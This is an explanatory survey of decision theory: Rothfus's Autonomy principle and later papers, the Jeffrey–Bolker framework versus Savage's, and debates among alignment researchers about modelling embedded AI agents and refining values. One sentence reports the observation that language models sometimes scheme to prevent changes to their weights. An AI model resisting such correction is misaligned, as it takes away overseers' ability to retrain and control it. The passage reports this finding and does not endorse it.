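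Another defense treats a free choice as an intervention, a change from outside that breaks the usual links between an act and its causes. A standard axiom of causal modeling implies that interventions are probabilistically independent of whatever they don't affect. However, Stern (2024), in *The Chances of Choices*, argues that the axiom doesn't imply that agents should treat their own interventions as independent in this way when they have "exotic evidence". It is also hard to deny that anyone could predict a causalist. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can still make money by adjusting the prizes. They also point out that anyone who knows a deterministic computer program's source code can predict it perfectly.

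Rothfus's own argument for Autonomy appeals instead to what happens to an agent's plans. That may show that it would be useful to see your acts as Autonomy requires, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports seeing them that way. This objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it weakens the claim that every fully rational agent satisfies Autonomy, including one that has studied the predictor's record. Rothfus's result offers that agent little guidance unless it can be rational to set the record aside.

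Wolfgang Spohn, Rothfus's supervisor at Konstanz, also brings evidence and causation together, but from the opposite starting point. He presents his 2012 theory as a form of causal decision theory, though Oesterheld and Conitzer list it among those that recommend taking one box. Spohn argues that agents should include their own decision situation, meaning the beliefs and aims behind the act, in their causal model. That situation influences both the predictor and the act. An agent that evaluates the situation and the act together can therefore count the million as a causal result of being disposed to take one box.

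Spohn thus revises the causal model to fit the evidence about the predictor, whereas Rothfus requires the agent's beliefs to fit the ordinary causal model. Spohn's approach accounts better for the predictor's record, but a traditional causalist will object that the agent's earlier state, like the contents of the box, is already fixed when the agent chooses. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post on an online forum, also argues that causal and evidential expectations should be equal, and adjusts the causal expectations to match. Its betting argument applies only to acts with a nonzero probability, and the loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely.

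### Rothfus's later papers

Rothfus (2022) tries changing the causal rule itself in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, a response to Jack Spencer. Spencer had used a sequence of choices to show that standard versions of the rule violate his "Guaranteed Principle", which concerns options that are guaranteed to do better. Rothfus attributes the violation to causalists valuing present and future acts differently, and proposes a version that values both in the same way. This version satisfies the principle in Spencer's example, but Rothfus also shows that treating present and future acts alike is not enough to satisfy it in general.

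Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similarly mixed verdict on a related repair, in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed to in advance. Such an agent would refuse the seller's 20-cent offer on Monday, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. It would still lose money on average if the seller offered only the two boxes, since it would then have only one choice to make. The repair can also give odd advice. Suppose a predictor scans you on Friday and you face the Newcomb problem on Saturday. If you also have to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, you take one box, because that is the policy you would have chosen on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, your first choice comes after the scan, so you take both.

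"Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice" (2024) returns to the charge of dynamic inconsistency, which critics had by then made against both causal and evidential decision theory. Rothfus shows that, under the assumptions about belief that make these charges valid, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent. This weakens Ahmed's case for switching to evidential decision theory, since the switch may only replace one set of failures with another. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson makes a related point with a sequence of choices in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists.

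Neither later paper retracts the dissertation. Autonomy rules out the beliefs on which Ahmed's example depends, so even after the 2024 result, a defender of Autonomy can reject the assumptions behind the charges. But Rothfus's aim has become more modest, since the dissertation proposed a single solution and the 2024 article surveys several lessons that theorists might draw. This may not reflect a late change of mind, because he first gave talks under the 2024 title before he finished the dissertation.

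## The case for modelling artificial agents in Jeffrey's framework

Rothfus's results on planning apply to rational agents of any kind, but the only known evidence of his part in Herrmann and Mohseni's case for modelling artificial agents in Jeffrey's framework is a LessWrong comment by Herrmann. On December 31, 2024, Herrmann recommended "My writeup with Gerard about Jeffrey-Bolker" to readers interested in embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the world they reason about. He gives no surname, but Gerard is almost certainly Rothfus, his co-author on "Deference and Decision". Rothfus, Herrmann and Mohseni have no known text signed by all three.

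Herrmann was replying to Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024). Salamon asks whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would end up maximizing the expected value of a fixed utility function, as in the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern ("VNM"). She notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. They may be converging on this kind of agency or imitating what people have predicted about them. Herrmann suggests that anyone looking for alternatives could change what an agent ranks, not only how it ranks things. His example is the framework that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

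Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein made the fuller argument on February 4, 2025, in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. Benjamin Levinstein, who is affiliated with the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the AI company Anthropic, also co-wrote, with Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, which is about when to delegate decisions to AI systems. Rothfus did not co-write either paper.

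The February post is about the choice of framework, which determines what an agent has beliefs and preferences about. This is separate from the choice between the evidential and causal rules for choosing an act. People often associate Jeffrey's framework with the evidential rule because he first stated that rule in it, but causal theorists such as James Joyce use the framework too. Someone who sides with Rothfus on Newcomb problems can therefore accept the post's argument.

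### Acts that the agent thinks impossible

Herrmann and colleagues want a model of an embedded agent to satisfy two conditions. Richness requires the model to contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about its own acts and beliefs. Austerity requires it to contain only events the agent thinks possible. They argue that Savage's framework violates both.

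In Savage's framework, states describe everything outside the agent's control, and any function from states to consequences counts as an act. If the agent's preferences among acts obey his axioms, there is a probability $P$ and a utility $u$ such that the agent ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The agent has to rank every such function, however absurd. Suppose the states are heads and tails and the consequences are peace and nuclear war. One of the four possible functions brings war if the coin lands heads and peace if it lands tails. Nobody believes they could perform this act, but Savage's agent must still rank it against the others. The number of acts also grows quickly. With 10 states and 10 consequences, each state can be assigned any of the 10 consequences, so the agent has to rank $10^{10}$ acts, or ten billion.

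Savage included them so that an agent's choices between bets could reveal its beliefs. To find out whether I think rain is more likely than not, you can offer me a prize if it rains or the same prize if it stays dry, and see which I choose. If every consequence can be paired with every state, there are enough such bets to determine my beliefs exactly. As *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* explains, Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

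Savage's framework fails the richness condition because acts are functions, not events, so the agent assigns them no probability. A program that manages the computers it runs on could not represent the thought "I will probably shut down this machine tonight". Savage's agent must also regard the states as independent of what it does, which is awkward for a trading program whose purchases move the price.

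### Bolker's theorem

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent ranks propositions. "The price will rise", "I will buy" and "tomorrow I will be confident that the price will rise" all belong to a single collection, along with anything the agent can build from them using "and", "or" and "not". The agent leaves out whatever it thinks impossible. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it "makes no use of the notion of a gamble".

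The central axiom is averaging. If propositions A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" must rank level with both. In the parcel example, "book or sample" fell between the book's 10 and the free sample's 2. Someone who enjoys suspense might violate the axiom by preferring to hear "one of your friends is visiting" rather than which friend it is, whoever it is.

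Without bets, Jeffrey's framework derives probabilities from how much one proposition changes the desirability of another when the two are joined by "or". The book had a probability of 0.2 and the sample 0.6. Suppose the remaining 0.2 is the probability of a catalog, which is worth 2, like the sample. "Book or sample" is worth 4, but "book or catalog" is worth (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.4 = 6. The book makes less difference to the sample because the sample is more probable. If the two results had been the same, the sample and the catalog would have been equally probable. A further axiom, impartiality, requires that if two equally desirable propositions give the same result in this test with one added proposition, they do so with every other.

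Bolker proved that if a complete and consistent ranking satisfies averaging, impartiality and a continuity condition, there is a probability $P$ and a quantity $v$ such that the agent ranks propositions by

$$\text{des}(A) = \frac{v(A)}{P(A)}$$

Both $P$ and $v$ add up over incompatible propositions, which gives Jeffrey's averaging formula. The theorem also assumes that the collection of propositions is "atomless", meaning that the agent can always divide a proposition into finer ones.

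At a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Bolker, who proved the theorem, was candid in saying this, since it suggests that the impartiality axiom brings back some of what Jeffrey wanted to avoid. But the agent still never has to rank an act it thinks impossible, so the argument from austerity holds.

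### Why preferences need not reveal beliefs

Savage's absurd acts do help to derive a unique probability from an agent's preferences. In a reply to a reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of its authors points out that Bolker's theorem does not generally yield one, because two different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same ranking.

For example, suppose an agent is waiting for a shipment that it thinks is as likely to be on time as late, and it gives these outcomes desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can also describe the agent as giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The table divides "on time" into "early" and "on the day" to show that the ranking stays the same for finer propositions too.

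| News about the shipment | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| On time (early or on the day) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| On the day | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| On the day or late | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Late | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

We multiply each probability by 1 + des/2 and divide each desirability by the same factor. Their product, $v$, doesn't change, so an event's desirability is still the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of its parts. The factor has to be positive, and it is here because every desirability on the original scale is above −2. If desirabilities were unbounded both above and below, every such factor would be negative for some event, so the probabilities would be unique. We could also make them unique by adding the agent's direct judgments about which of two events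 is more likely.

If you only want to predict what a desirability maximizer will choose, the ambiguity is harmless, because both descriptions give the same predictions. It matters when you want to pass the agent's values on to another system, because the agent's ranking doesn't determine which values are the real ones. Suppose an assistant has to choose a courier for the agent, using its own reliable forecasts. One courier has a 40% chance of being early and a 60% chance of being late, and the other always delivers on the day, which is worth 0 on both descriptions. By the original values, the risky courier is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the assistant should choose it. By the new values, it is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8, so the assistant should avoid it.

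The ambiguity also affects Rothfus's principle of Autonomy. Suppose I am as likely as not to bet that a fair coin will land heads. The bet wins or loses me 1, and not betting is worth 0. I give heads a probability of 0.5 whether or not I bet, as Autonomy requires. If we redescribe me by the same method, my probability of heads becomes 0.625 overall and 0.75 given that I bet. I now violate Autonomy, although my ranking of propositions hasn't changed. An observer who knew only that ranking couldn't tell whether I satisfied the principle.

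In practice an observer of an AI system knows even less, because Bolker's theorem takes the whole ranking as given, while the observer sees only what the system does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) draws this contrast with the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker, and finds that very different goals can fit the same behavior. So the problem of inferring values from choices would remain if we went back to Savage, whose theorem gives a unique answer only to someone who also knows how the agent ranks acts it could never perform.

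### Objections to the framework

One reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Savage's terms can cover the agent too, because a state is whatever determines the consequence when combined with the act, and need not be a state of the outside world. For the trading program, we could use states such as "the price will rise if I buy and stay the same if I don't". This is a reasonable way to handle the program's influence on the price, but it doesn't provide a probability that the program will buy. If the states also specify whether the program buys, we get more absurd acts, including functions that yield the results of selling in a state where the program buys. Some decision theorists would say that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts it is still deliberating about, but even they need a way to represent its beliefs about what it will do next month.

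The same reader thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework needs more structured information from the agent than a simple preference ordering. Savage's theorem also needs a good deal of structure, but the complaint has some force against the atomless collection of propositions, because no computer with finite memory can keep drawing ever finer distinctions. Another reader proposes skipping Bolker's theorem and taking the probability axioms and Jeffrey's averaging formula as the starting point. That seems fine for someone who designs an agent and chooses its probabilities, but it doesn't help someone trying to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences.

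Austerity makes it harder to reason about what would have happened otherwise. Once I am certain that I chose room A, the model no longer includes the possibility that I choose room B. One of the authors replies that most such thoughts are about the future. Suppose I face a series of similar choices between two rooms, one of which holds $100, and I see the contents of both after each choice. "I should have entered room B" then gives me a useful lesson for next time, and the model can represent that lesson without the counterfactual.

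That reply works for repeated choices, but in counterfactual mugging there may be no next time. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a large sum, provided it expects you would have paid a small one on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the small sum. The only reason to pay is what you would have received on heads, and an austere agent has already removed heads from its model. Many people would refuse to pay and will see no problem here. Those who think an agent should pay will have to give it a plan before the toss, while both outcomes are still possible. Huttegger and Rothfus's planning conditionals can represent such a plan, but their account gives the agent no reason to follow the plan if it is no longer best after the toss.

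The framework in its standard form also assumes complete and consistent preferences. A reader who wants to describe agents that start out inconsistent and then modify themselves considers this a serious limit. The reply in the thread is that one can weaken the axioms and still have the agent rank propositions. Richard Bradley has done this for incomplete preferences. For circular preferences, the reply cites no such work outside the theory of group choice. This gap is significant if the framework is to apply to today's language models, whose beliefs and values Mohseni himself considers often incoherent.

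### Demski's case and Kosoy's doubts

Abram Demski (2020) had already recommended the framework to alignment researchers in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function defined on complete physical descriptions of the world. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, such descriptions need not exist. The agent evaluates events it can think about, and it can evaluate "the table is broken" as directly as a statement about quarks.

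His example is a button that you can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that computes the utility of a whole history would search for the day of the press, and would search forever if there is none. An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will never press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 for never, 0.25 for the first day, 0.125 for the second, and so on. Its situation is then worth 0. After one day without a press, the probability of never is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and the situation is worth about −3.3. After two days it is worth −6. The agent can do these calculations even though it cannot compute the utility of the history in which nobody presses the button.

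Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and was not persuaded that it shows a need for the framework. She doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions. She also shows that Demski's solution depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and that the agent presses the button on day $n$ exactly when the program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate the first thousand days, but no program can compute the probability that the agent ever presses the button, because it equals the probability that a random program halts.

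Demski later said that he had combined three points into one contrast. The points about defining beliefs and utilities on events do not depend on computability, and neither does Herrmann and colleagues' argument. Kosoy's other objection is harder for them to avoid. She agrees that an agent's values should survive changes in its understanding of physics, but thinks the framework offers only a hint of how. A full account would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their desirabilities as it learns. She adds that her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with this problem while keeping a utility function, though it has drawbacks of its own. Herrmann and colleagues do not offer the account she asks for, and they say explicitly that the framework doesn't solve every problem of embedded agency.

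### Refining one's values

Some of what Kosoy found missing appears in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), by the philosopher Alex John London and Mohseni. The paper extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents that discover finer distinctions among their options. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could divide it in several ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what they want.

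Their main theorem is that refining your best option before you choose has a strictly positive expected value, if refining is free. The agent must think that closer thought might reveal a difference between the finer options. It must also not expect the option to turn out better or worse on average, since otherwise it should already have changed its valuation. Suppose you value "divide the orange" at 5. There is a 50% chance that reflection will reveal nothing, so that both ways of dividing it are worth 5. There is a 50% chance that it will show one way to be worth 8 and the other 2, each equally likely to be the way you would have divided it. The average is 5 in either case. But once you can tell the two ways apart, you can choose the better one, so the expected value of reflecting first is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. The proof generalizes this. If two finer options are worth $u_1$ and $u_2$,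 and $q$ is the probability of getting the first when you don't distinguish them, then

$$\max(u_1, u_2) \ge q\,u_1 + (1 - q)\,u_2$$

and the left side is greater whenever the two values differ. If reflection has a cost, you should continue for as long as the expected gain is at least as great as the cost, which in the example means paying up to 1.5. London and Mohseni prove similar results for bargaining. In the extreme case, where each side cares only about the part that the other doesn't want, both payoffs double.

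The theorem relies on the agent being able to choose between the finer options. Dividing "buy a lottery ticket" into "buy a winning ticket" and "buy a losing ticket" reveals a large difference in value, but that doesn't help someone who can't tell which ticket will win. The paper also makes only a modest case for Jeffrey's framework over its rivals. London and Mohseni chose it because an atomless collection already contains every finer description of an act, and they suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework. They state the uniqueness part of Bolker's theorem more strictly than the shipment example allows, but this doesn't affect their proof, which takes probabilities and utilities as given.

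For alignment, the more important restriction is that London and Mohseni model only learning in which an agent specifies more precisely the commitments it already endorses. The arborist, for example, wanted the seeds all along. If designers give an AI system the wrong goals, refinement will help it pursue those goals more effectively, and the theorem gives it no reason to replace them.
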